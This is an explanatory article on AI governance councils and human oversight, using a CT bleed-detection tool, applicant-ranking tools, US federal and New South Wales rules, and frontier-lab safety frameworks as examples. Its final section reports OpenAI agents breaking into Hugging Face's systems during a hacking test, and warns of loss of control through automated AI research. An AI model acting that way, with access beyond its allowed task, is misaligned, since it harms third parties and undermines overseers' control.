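# Human oversight and governance councils in AI risk assessment

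## What human oversight and governance councils are, and where they enter a risk assessment

In an artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment, an organisation that builds or uses an AI system identifies the harms the system could cause, judges how likely and how severe each one is, chooses safeguards, and decides whether it can accept the risk that remains. People take part through governance councils and human oversight. A governance council is a standing group inside the organisation, sometimes called a board or committee, that reviews AI systems and has a stated say over their use. Human oversight is the work of people whom the organisation assigns to monitor a system and to intervene when its behaviour or output creates risk. For example, a hospital committee that decides whether doctors may use a diagnostic program is a governance council, and a doctor who checks the program's reading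 of a patient's scan exercises human oversight.

Human oversight and governance councils depend on each other. A council approves a system partly because it expects reviewers to catch mistakes, and reviewers rely on the time, training and authority the organisation gives them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. It applies the framework in detail to a tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images). The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage, and may move a scan up the queue for the radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. The example shows how a hospital could arrange oversight, but it is not evidence that the arrangement works, because it includes no measurements from a hospital.

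### The steps of an assessment

The assessment has eight steps. The table applies them to the CT tool and shows one way of dividing the work.

| Step | For the CT tool | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Find acute bleeding on emergency head scans | The radiology department |
| Identify harms | Missed bleeds, late diagnoses, needless treatment | Radiologists and safety staff |
| Rate likelihood and severity | How often the tool misses a bleed, and what a delay costs the patient | Safety staff, with radiologists |
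| Choose safeguards | A radiologist reads every scan; a senior colleague audits a sample | Department and safety staff |
| Judge residual risk | How many bleeds both tool and radiologist would miss | Safety staff propose, the council weighs |
| Approve | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | The council decides |
| Monitor | Check each output; follow trends over months | Reviewers act |
| Reassess | After an incident, a software update or a new scanner | Safety staff report, the council decides again |

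Other schemes divide the same work differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, uses four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. The four form a cycle, so the assessment continues after approval.

The fifth step depends on the distinction between inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's patients have a bleed in a given year and that the tool misses 50 of them. If the hospital relied on the tool alone, the inherent risk would be those 50 missed bleeds. If radiologists also read every scan and catch 45 of the 50, the residual risk is five missed bleeds. But if they have grown used to accepting the tool's output without enough checking, a tendency called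 automation bias, they might catch only 25, leaving 25 missed. A council that approves the tool expecting five missed bleeds is relying on an estimate of how its radiologists will behave, and it needs evidence for that estimate as much as for the tool's accuracy.

Whether five missed bleeds are acceptable depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation is willing to bear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, organisations often set this level implicitly, through their policies and habits, and no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. It therefore matters a great deal who makes that decision.

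Some organisations match the approver to the size of the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sorts its products into five levels of model risk. At the top level, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. One level down, the leader of the business unit approves it. At the middle level, engineering teams document the safeguards and test results, which are subject to periodic review. At the two lowest levels, the teams only document the results. NVIDIA repeats an assessment when a product changes significantly or a serious hazard occurs. If the risk rating rises, the next version needs the stricter form of approval before release. The graders gave the company half marks for its go/no-go protocols and found no mention of a risk committee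 at management level.

Proposals for hospitals rely more on a council. In *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), a council screens every proposed use against the organisation's aims and ethical position, then checks the tool itself for regulatory approval, security and fit with existing systems. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) recommends a council of clinical leaders, data governance officers, heads of IT and security, compliance experts and people responsible for finances. That mix is useful for the CT tool because the radiologists may know little about what happens when images fail to reach the server, and the IT staff cannot judge how a late diagnosis affects a patient.

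### Human oversight and its three layers

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

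The word "deliberate" excludes the colleague who happens to notice a mistake. An organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Dividing the work among several overseers can leave it unclear who is responsible. When the same researchers described an AI hiring system in this format, they found a risk that neither of the two people formally in charge of oversight would take responsibility.

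An overseer can be in the loop, approving each decision before it takes effect, or on the loop, watching and stepping in when needed. The radiologist using the CT tool is in the loop for diagnosis, because no diagnosis goes out until the radiologist signs the report. If the tool also reorders the queue of waiting scans by itself, the radiologist is on the loop for the queue, because the new order takes effect at once and the radiologist can change it. Some systems allow only on-the-loop oversight, such as the automated insulin pump, another case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which adjusts a patient's dose during sleep.

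Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what people watch and how soon they can act.

In real-time oversight, the overseer halts, changes or overrides individual AI outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct an error in an AI-drafted report on one patient.

Systemic oversight concerns patterns across many cases. It aims to prevent future harm by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the workflow around it. For example, a reviewer looking at a month of results may find that the tool does worse on scans of patients who have had brain surgery, which would be hard to see from a single scan.

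Compliance oversight concerns rules and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the supplier retrain the tool. Regulators also work at this layer and can restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification.

One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who overrides an output is acting in real time, and if they then report the error as part of a suspicious pattern, they also provide evidence for the systemic layer. A governance council belongs mainly to the systemic layer because it makes decisions about the tool and rarely about individual patients.

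### What each person sees and may do

Suppose the hospital installs a new CT scanner, and the tool, which was trained on images from other machines, begins to miss small bleeds. Gaube and colleagues list differences between scanners among the known weaknesses of such tools. Each of the four people or bodies in charge would encounter the problem in a different form.

The reading radiologist sees one patient's current and earlier scans, the clinical notes, and the tool's markings with a confidence score. Here the radiologist spots a small bleed that the tool left unmarked. To protect this patient, the radiologist may override the tool, write the correct finding into the report, ask for a second opinion and alert the neurosurgeons, all without anyone's permission. The radiologist cannot change the tool, and cannot tell from one miss whether it needs changing. Others can follow up on the discrepancy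 only if the radiologist reports it.

The senior radiologist audits finished work using software that records diagnoses and flags possible errors, and finds that most of the recent overrides come from the new scanner. People at this level can restrict or suspend the tool and require an update from the supplier. In the illustration by Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the supplier.

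The clinical safety officer sees trends in how often the tool raises an alert, how often doctors disagree with it, and how long it takes to process a scan, but not the images themselves. The alert rate has dropped since the new scanner arrived. This could mean that the tool is missing more bleeds or that there are fewer bleeds to find, and it takes the senior radiologist's audit to tell which. The officer judges how much harm the pattern could do across all patients and escalates it, which means passing the case under a stated rule to someone with more authority or expertise.

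In England this role is set out in two standards for health software, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that use their products. Both call for a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* Since July 2025 the law has allowed for standards with which health bodies "must comply", but they still only have to "have regard to" the current versions, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. The review drew on 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, all of which named the governance of AI as a gap. Its consultation closed in September 2026. Many NHS organisations fail to comply with the standards, and EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* covers a 2026 study by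 Roy-Highley and colleagues of the reasons.

The council works from written reports: the audit, the safety officer's assessment and perhaps the supplier's reply. It may limit the tool to certain groups of patients, as the radiology governance committee does in the published illustration. Here it could bar the tool from scans made on the new machine until the supplier has retrained it. The council's decision protects every future patient, but it comes last in the process and can be no better than the reports the council receives.

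### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of successful oversight, each harder to reach than the last. At the first, handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if a network failure stops scans from reaching the tool, radiologists go on reading them themselves. To do so, they must notice the failure and still have the skill to read scans without the tool.

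Detecting errors is harder, because the tool is working and its output looks normal. The overseer has to recognise a wrong answer and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is visible at all, whether the overseer can see it, and whether the available intervention helps.

Synergy means that people and a system together do better than either would alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that among 100 patients with a bleed the tool finds 95 and an unaided radiologist finds 92. If the two together find 94, the radiologist may well have caught some of the tool's errors but must also have overruled it in some cases where it was right, and the hospital would have done better with the tool alone. If they find 98, there is synergy, which requires the radiologist to correct the tool's errors without overruling its correct findings.

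Most rules and job descriptions do not specify which of the three they require, although the demands on the overseer differ greatly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access), command of their own conduct (self-control) and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have the authority and knowledge but be too tired to meet the self-control condition.

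The time reviewers have also matters. Faas and colleagues asked four small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and concerned students' tests, so their results can't be used to estimate error rates in medicine, but a hospital that gives its radiologists an AI tool and shortens the time for each scan should expect the same complaint.

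### The powers of a body, and whether it decides

The word "council" reveals little about what a group can do. Its powers, from weakest to strongest, may be:

- to advise, which leaves the person who receives the advice free to do something else;
- to set conditions, for example that the hospital may use the CT tool only while a radiologist reads every scan;
- to delay, so that nothing happens until the supplier has tested the tool on the hospital's own images;
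- to refuse, which keeps the tool out;
- to stop a system already in use.

The last power is the hardest to exercise because by then the hospital has paid for the tool and arranged its work around it. Doctors who have used it for years may also have lost some of the skill they would need without it. Stopping also has to be quick, but councils meet only at intervals. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* therefore describes a plan for governing software that predicts how long patients will stay, under which named clinicians could stop its use if it behaved abnormally.

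How much authority an overseer has is separate from how many patients it covers. The radiologist reading a scan can fully overrule the AI tool, but only for that patient, whereas an advisory council considers all patients but has no power to overrule the tool.

A body decides if its answer takes effect without anyone else's agreement, and only recommends if someone else can overrule it. Which kind a council is becomes clear when it opposes a system that the chief executive supports. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, the policy on health software makes the chief executive or the director of health informatics responsible for authorising each deployment and accepting any residual clinical risk on the trust's behalf. The same executive nominates the clinical safety officer. An organisation can assess risk thoroughly under this arrangement, but one person makes the final decision.

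Independence and authority also matter for bodies that review failures after they happen. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where doctors review deaths and complications, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) extends the practice to clinical AI. The paper would require the meetings to be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee, have explicit authority to assign corrective actions and follow them up, and use a defined threshold for escalation. Without these, it warns, the meetings may describe failures without correcting them. Companies that develop general-purpose AI have internal panels, advisory committees, trusts and ethics boards, and these names also don't show whether management can overrule them.

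### Who should have the last word

There are five rival views on who should oversee an AI system. The first favours an internal council, whose members know the organisation and can refuse a use before anyone depends on it. The second prefers a committee of the board, because it stands above the managers who want to release the product. Supporters of the third want a person to review each case, arguing that only someone who looks at the particular patient or applicant can tell when the system has that person wrong. Supporters of the fourth want outside auditors and regulators, because they doubt that anyone on the payroll can be relied on to stop a profitable system. The fifth favours automated monitors backed by people. For example, *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a proof of concept that checks each action a clinical AI proposes before the action takes effect, and can reduce the AI's autonomy.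 It claims no safety benefit yet.

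## The case for a council that approves or refuses each AI use

Before an employer signs a contract for an AI tool, a governance council raises issues that the department buying it could have thought of but had no particular reason to. Suppose a recruiting department wants a tool that ranks job applicants because its recruiters can't keep up, and has compared suppliers on price and speed. An employment lawyer on the council would ask whether the ranking disadvantages people whom discrimination law protects. A data scientist would ask whose past hiring decisions the supplier trained the tool on. A security officer would ask where the CVs go, and an operations manager would point out that recruiters have about a minute per application and will probably follow the ranking.

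Supporters also want one standard for the whole organisation. Without a council, whoever holds the budget usually decides, so a cautious manager may spend months on legal checks for a minor tool while a bolder one puts a riskier tool into use within a week. A council also records what it approved, on what conditions, and who accepted the remaining risk, so investigators know whom to question if the tool later causes harm.

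Between 2016 and 2019 Revenue NSW, which collects debts for the Australian state of New South Wales, unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts without human oversight. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* reports that the system sometimes emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people. A lawyer and someone who worked with people in debt might have caught the problem in advance, though the case shows only that the agency did not catch it alone.

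A good questionnaire could prompt many of the same questions more cheaply. But a council can also hold up the contract until someone answers them, if the organisation gives it that power.

### How a council is set up

A council gets its powers from its charter, which should state which uses need approval, whether a refusal binds the department that wants the tool, and who hears an appeal. *Creating an AI Council*, by Microsoft manager Karuana Gatimu, offers a template for the company's customers and does not describe Microsoft's own internal reviews. In this template, a core team drawn from management, law, risk, ethics, data, technology, human resources and other functions conducts the reviews and makes day-to-day decisions. It can consult a network of experts inside and outside the organisation. A steering committee of senior executives sets the direction, approves the budget and endorses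 the council's recommendations. A wider group of people who build, use or are affected by the systems helps propose and evaluate them.

Gatimu wants the council to have autonomy and authority, and gives it the job of approving or rejecting proposals. But the template does not cover what happens when the core team refuses a tool that the chief executive, who may sit on the steering committee, wants to buy. An employer that adopts the template has to settle this in its charter. The council's duties in the template also include promoting AI within the organisation, which could make members reluctant to refuse proposals.

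A senior executive who chairs the council can make departments obey a refusal but may also have promised the savings that the tool is supposed to bring, while an outside chair has less reason to want the tool but cannot give orders. A council that reports to the head of IT will also find it awkward to refuse a system that person has already chosen. Reporting to the chief executive or a board committee reduces that difficulty.

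A quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid decision. If the charter requires only five of nine members, five people could approve the ranking tool while the lawyer and the data scientist are both away, and the decision would lack the mix of knowledge that justified having a council. The charter can instead name the disciplines that must be present for each kind of use.

A team starts a proposal by filling in an intake form. For the ranking tool, the team would state what the ranking decides, whom it affects, what data it uses, who supplies the tool, how recruiters will work with it, how it performed in tests, and who in the organisation will be responsible for it. A member of staff then sorts the proposal by risk level. A spelling corrector for job adverts might go ahead once the team has filed the form, a program that drafts interview questions might need one reviewer's agreement, and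 the ranking tool would go to the full council. NVIDIA's policy, described above, reserves committee approval for the top level of risk.

The council can approve, approve with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse. A department may appeal against a refusal, and the charter should require someone who did not sponsor the tool to decide that appeal within a fixed time and give written reasons. An applicant may also appeal against a rejection in which the tool played a part, which requires a person who can review the application again. Councils tend to plan for appeals from departments because departments complain to them directly, whereas applicants may never learn that a tool ranked them.

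### AI Governance Boards in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 (copy published by ACLU, 2025). It requires every agency covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, including the large departments, to convene an AI Governance Board. A Deputy Secretary or an official of equal rank chairs the board, and the agency's Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Biden administration had already set up such boards, and OMB kept them (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*).

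On paper, the board is the mixed body that supporters want, but OMB did not give it a vote on each use. It coordinates and governs AI issues in general, while trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" decide whether to accept the risk of a particular system. OMB encourages agencies to choose the official responsible for the programme's results, who knows the work best but also has the most to gain from the tool.

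OMB reserves its strictest rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. It presumes that 15 categories of use qualify, including hiring. For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the tool before deployment;
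- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor the tool's performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment does part of a council's work. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer within the agency who took no part in developing the tool checks the assessment for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk, and that person signs. This gives the agency what supporters of councils ask for, a decision by a named person, with one reviewer instead of a panel.

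Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must first assess the particular system and explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct essential agency work. The officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year, and the agency publishes a summary. The officer can also exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices by certifying it, although the agency should still apply them where practicable. The officer who decides whether to waive a safeguard also has a duty to promote AI adoption.

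Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. OMB makes agencies and their Chief AI Officers responsible for this and gives the board no separate power to order a use discontinued. The compliance deadline was in April 2026, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some departments were still working on the requirements.

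A directive that the Department of Homeland Security revised in September 2026 lets its Chief AI Officer and designated officials approve AI uses and require the retirement of any that violate the directive, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer may also waive any requirement of the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, after coordinating with relevant officials and documenting the reasons. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He objected that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiry date. Because waivers must stay consistent with governmentwide policy, the officer presumably still has to meet OMB's conditions before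 dropping a minimum practice. Bowman's criticism therefore applies most clearly to prohibitions that the department set for itself.

In August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the federal government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, applied the still-active M-25-21 to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) presumes that a tool that ranks or scores applicants is high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption if, among other conditions, an authorised official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, examines the full application, and reaches a conclusion that the record justifies. If officials merely approve the ranking, the AI is still a principal basis for the decision, and the minimum practices apply.

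The same ranking tool can therefore fall inside or outside the strictest rules depending on how carefully recruiters read. The agency has to classify the tool before it has seen much of how they read. An official documents the classification and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who may later reverse a finding that the use is not high-impact.

Under Kupor's model wording for these determinations, a case reopens when the tool, criteria, workflow or context changes materially, or when tests show that the review controls are not working as documented. OMB similarly asks agencies to plan reassessments after significant modifications, including a change in a system's purpose. Bowman described how easily the purpose can change when one office adopts a model that another office built and reviewed for a different mission, leaving a privacy analysis that may no longer fit.

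Two later changes affect the paperwork around the boards. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) told agencies to add terms on those principles to their contracts for large language models and to give users a way to report outputs that violate them. In September 2026 an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that agencies need not reissue older documents. Old and new charters may therefore use different names for the same technology.

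### Advice in New South Wales, separate tracks at Yale

Agencies in New South Wales must refer AI systems to a central committee if the state's assessment framework rates them as high or critical risk, but the committee can only advise. According to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, it has 12 members, a mix of independent experts and public servants. Edward Santow, a law professor and former Human Rights Commissioner, chairs it. The other members include data scientists, a cyber security specialist, an insurer's chief privacy officer, the state government's chief information and digital officer, and an assistant police commissioner. Agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", so each agency decides whether to stop a system and needs no waiver to depart from the committee's advice.

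The risk-rating process is stricter than the committee's powers. An agency answers a set of questions, and the framework uses the answers to generate a risk level and a list of required actions. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains that the agency can't complete the assessment and then decide to do nothing more. A public chatbot that helps people apply for government services would rate as high risk, because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, that rating triggers a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, accessibility requirements and referral to the committee. However, the agency supplies the answers, so it could get a lower rating by understating what its chatbot does.

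The state has changed the threshold for referral. The NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) gave it as a mid-range rating or higher after safeguards, while NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework*, a guide to an earlier version of the current scheme, gave it as a high or very high residual risk. Under either test, an agency that rated its own safeguards generously could stay below the threshold, and the committee would never see the system. Rating a chatbot by what it does, as in the state's current example, seems to leave less room for this. The committee's advice can have some force on the systems it does see. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes.

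Yale University divides AI oversight among several bodies, according to AI Council Toolkit's *Public Sector and Academia*, a guide to setting up councils. An advisory committee reviews assessments of AI tools before deployment, research ethics boards cover studies on people, and Yale New Haven Health, the affiliated hospital system, reviews clinical tools through its own Enterprise Healthcare AI Governance process. This division lets specialists judge the tools they know.

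The arrangement needs a rule for borderline cases. A program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs handles no patient data, but bad rankings would affect patients, and it is not obvious whether the clinical or the administrative reviewers would be in charge of the program. Expert review also does not settle who decides. At RDaSH, as described above, a single executive does.

### Scoring the tool that ranks applicants

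Many organisations compare risks by rating the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Suppose the employer's staff fear that the ranking tool will push suitable applicants from a protected group to the bottom of the list. Without safeguards, they rate this as likely (4) and give it the highest severity (5) because it would be unlawful and affect many people. The inherent risk is 4 × 5 = 20.

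The recruiting department proposes to test the rankings for differences between groups before launch, have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications every week, and let applicants ask for a second look. With these safeguards, the staff lower the likelihood score to 2. Severity stays at 5 because the harm would be just as bad if it happened. The residual risk is therefore 2 × 5 = 10, two points above the employer's limit of 8.

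| Council's option | What changes | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Recruiters go on reading applications themselves | None for the tool |
| Require more safeguards | Recruiters read every low-ranked application before anyone rejects it; likelihood falls to 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Narrow the use | The tool only sets the order in which recruiters read, and they read all applications; severity falls to 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
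| Accept the excess | A named executive signs for the risk, for a fixed period | 2 × 5 = 10 |

With severity at 5, the possible scores are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so only a likelihood of 1 meets the limit of 8. The council might miss this if it treats the proposal as "only two points over" and looks for a small improvement.

Narrowing the use works only if recruiters read every application. If they stop once they have found 20 people to interview, the tool has in effect rejected the applicants at the bottom of the list, and the severity is 5 again. The council should apply the same test as Kupor and ask what will determine the applicant's outcome in practice, regardless of the written procedure.

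If an executive accepts the excess risk, the council should record the executive's name, the reasons and an end date. Without an end date, a temporary exception can last as long as the tool is in use. The federal rules on waivers are a reasonable model because they require the Chief AI Officer to justify each waiver and recertify it every year.

Very different risks can get the same score, because each likelihood and severity number stands for a range. Suppose that a likelihood of 2 covers any chance from 1% to 10% a year, and a severity of 5 covers any loss of £1 million or more. A tool with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss and a tool with a 10% chance of a £20 million loss both score 10 (2 × 5), but their expected losses are £10,000 and £2 million a year. A fault that muddles interview bookings every week (5 × 2) also scores 10, although few people would consider it as serious as unlawful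 discrimination.

A single score also does not show who is harmed. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the tool wrongly puts 200 suitable applicants near the bottom, an error rate of 2%. If 1,000 applicants have a long career gap because of illness or caring for relatives, and 120 of the 200 errors affect them, their error rate is 12%, compared with about 0.9% for everyone else. The council would need the errors broken down by group to see this, so the intake form should require that breakdown.

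The residual risk also depends heavily on the drop in likelihood from 4 to 2, which is the proposing department's estimate of how well its own safeguards will work. The first New South Wales framework graded controls separately, on five levels from no control to very high control, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*. Separate grades let a council ask why a weekly sample should count as strong control. If recruiters trust the ranking and the likelihood is really 3, the residual risk is 15.

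Scoring tools one at a time also misses their combined risk. If ten tools each have a 5% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and their failures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will cause such harm. A central council is better placed than any department to notice this if it keeps a list of everything it has approved. A tool's score also leaves out the risk of refusing the tool. Recruiters who spend a minute on each of 10,000 applications make mistakes too, and may discriminate. In its impact assessment, OMB asks agencies to compare a tool's expected benefit with existing processes. A council that skips this comparison will tend to refuse tools that are flawed but better than current practice.

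### Delay, and approval without understanding

The usual complaint about councils is that they hold up harmless uses. OPM made a version of this complaint in its 2026 *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, which reported that agencies were being "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard and that federal hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Excess caution does harm if a tool would have helped people. Queues also form easily. A council that meets for two hours a month and spends 20 minutes on each proposal can handle 72 a year. If departments submit 120, 48 are still waiting at the end of the year.

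The reply is to review fewer proposals more thoroughly. If the same council sees only the 18 riskiest of 120 proposals, it has 80 minutes for each, and the other 102 need not wait for a meeting. The New South Wales Office for AI claims that its redesigned framework cut assessment time from days to under 30 minutes, with low-risk systems moving through quickly, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. The office's own figure does not show how long a high-risk system waits for the committee's advice. OMB also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so that a second department need not repeat the whole process. The council reviews the hiring tool once, before purchase, whereas any time the tool saves recurs with every vacancy.

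Sorting proposals by risk answers the objection only to the extent that the ratings are accurate. A low threshold for review brings back the queue, and a high one means that the council never sees some of the systems it exists to catch. Reviewing a random sample of the proposals rated low risk each year would be a sensible way for a council to check the ratings.

The objection that members approve what they don't understand is harder to answer. A lawyer, a finance director and a head of operations may have no way to judge a supplier's claim that its model is 94% accurate. If they approve the tool anyway, the council can make things worse, because the recruiting department can cite the approval and people later in the process may check the tool less, assuming the council has already checked it.

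Supporters can answer that members can judge evidence about what a model does without understanding how it works internally. Members can ask someone to submit 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or in a career gap, and compare the rankings within each pair, which does not require the supplier's code. OMB tells agencies that lack access to the code, model or data to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. A non-specialist can also ask for one applicant's score and a step-by-step account of how it follows from the scoring plan. If nobody in the room can give that account, the council has a good reason to refuse. Kupor uses much the same test when he treats a tool as likely to be high-impact if an official cannot trace its scores.

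The answer is convincing only if somebody competent designs the tests and reads the results. Gatimu's network of experts would meet this condition, as would the data scientists on the New South Wales committee. OMB's M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer who had no part in developing the system, but it does not require the reviewer to know statistics, and the reviewer may work for the same executive who wants the tool. An employer without its own specialist would have to pay for one, and supporters of councils should count that cost.

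As a council grows, each member may also take less responsibility for its decisions. If ten people approve a tool that later turns out to discriminate, each may have assumed that another had looked at the test results. The employer can guard against this by recording with each vote which member examined the tests and who signed off on the remaining risk.

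## The case for a safety committee that can hold back a model

An employer's council first sees a tool when a supplier offers it for sale. That is early enough for a program that ranks job applicants, because the program harms nobody until an employer uses it. But supporters of safety committees argue that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can cause serious harm while they are still building and testing a model, before any customer can refuse it.

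In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without being told each one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

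A model that is good at AI research could also do harm without breaking into anything, by helping to develop its successors faster than people can check them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026 partly for this reason. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he sees a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities will cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he thinks six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He puts full automation anywhere from several months to several years away and calls the evidence on this feedback loop very uncertain. This part of the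 argument therefore rests on a forecast rather than on an event that has already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The developer is also poorly placed to judge these risks alone, because it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and another month of work on safeguards would halve that chance. The expected loss is $500 million, so the month would avoid $250 million of it. If the delay costs the developer $100 million in lost sales, society gains from it. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage, the month is worth only $25 million to the company, and it loses money by waiting.

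Supporters therefore want a body whose members gain nothing from an early release. They also want it to apply a capability threshold set in advance, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which safeguards become mandatory. Setting the level early lets people argue about what counts as dangerous before anyone has a launch date to protect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists nine companies with such thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

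### OpenAI's procedure, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

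Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

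The procedure starts with automated tests of every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI also runs them on agents meant for internal use if they substantially extend what AI can do. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model.

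For each test, staff decide beforehand which score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. They put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It can weigh other evidence against the scores, including doubts about the tests.

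OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why a single score may not be enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts work with the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into attacks, and OpenAI rated it Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

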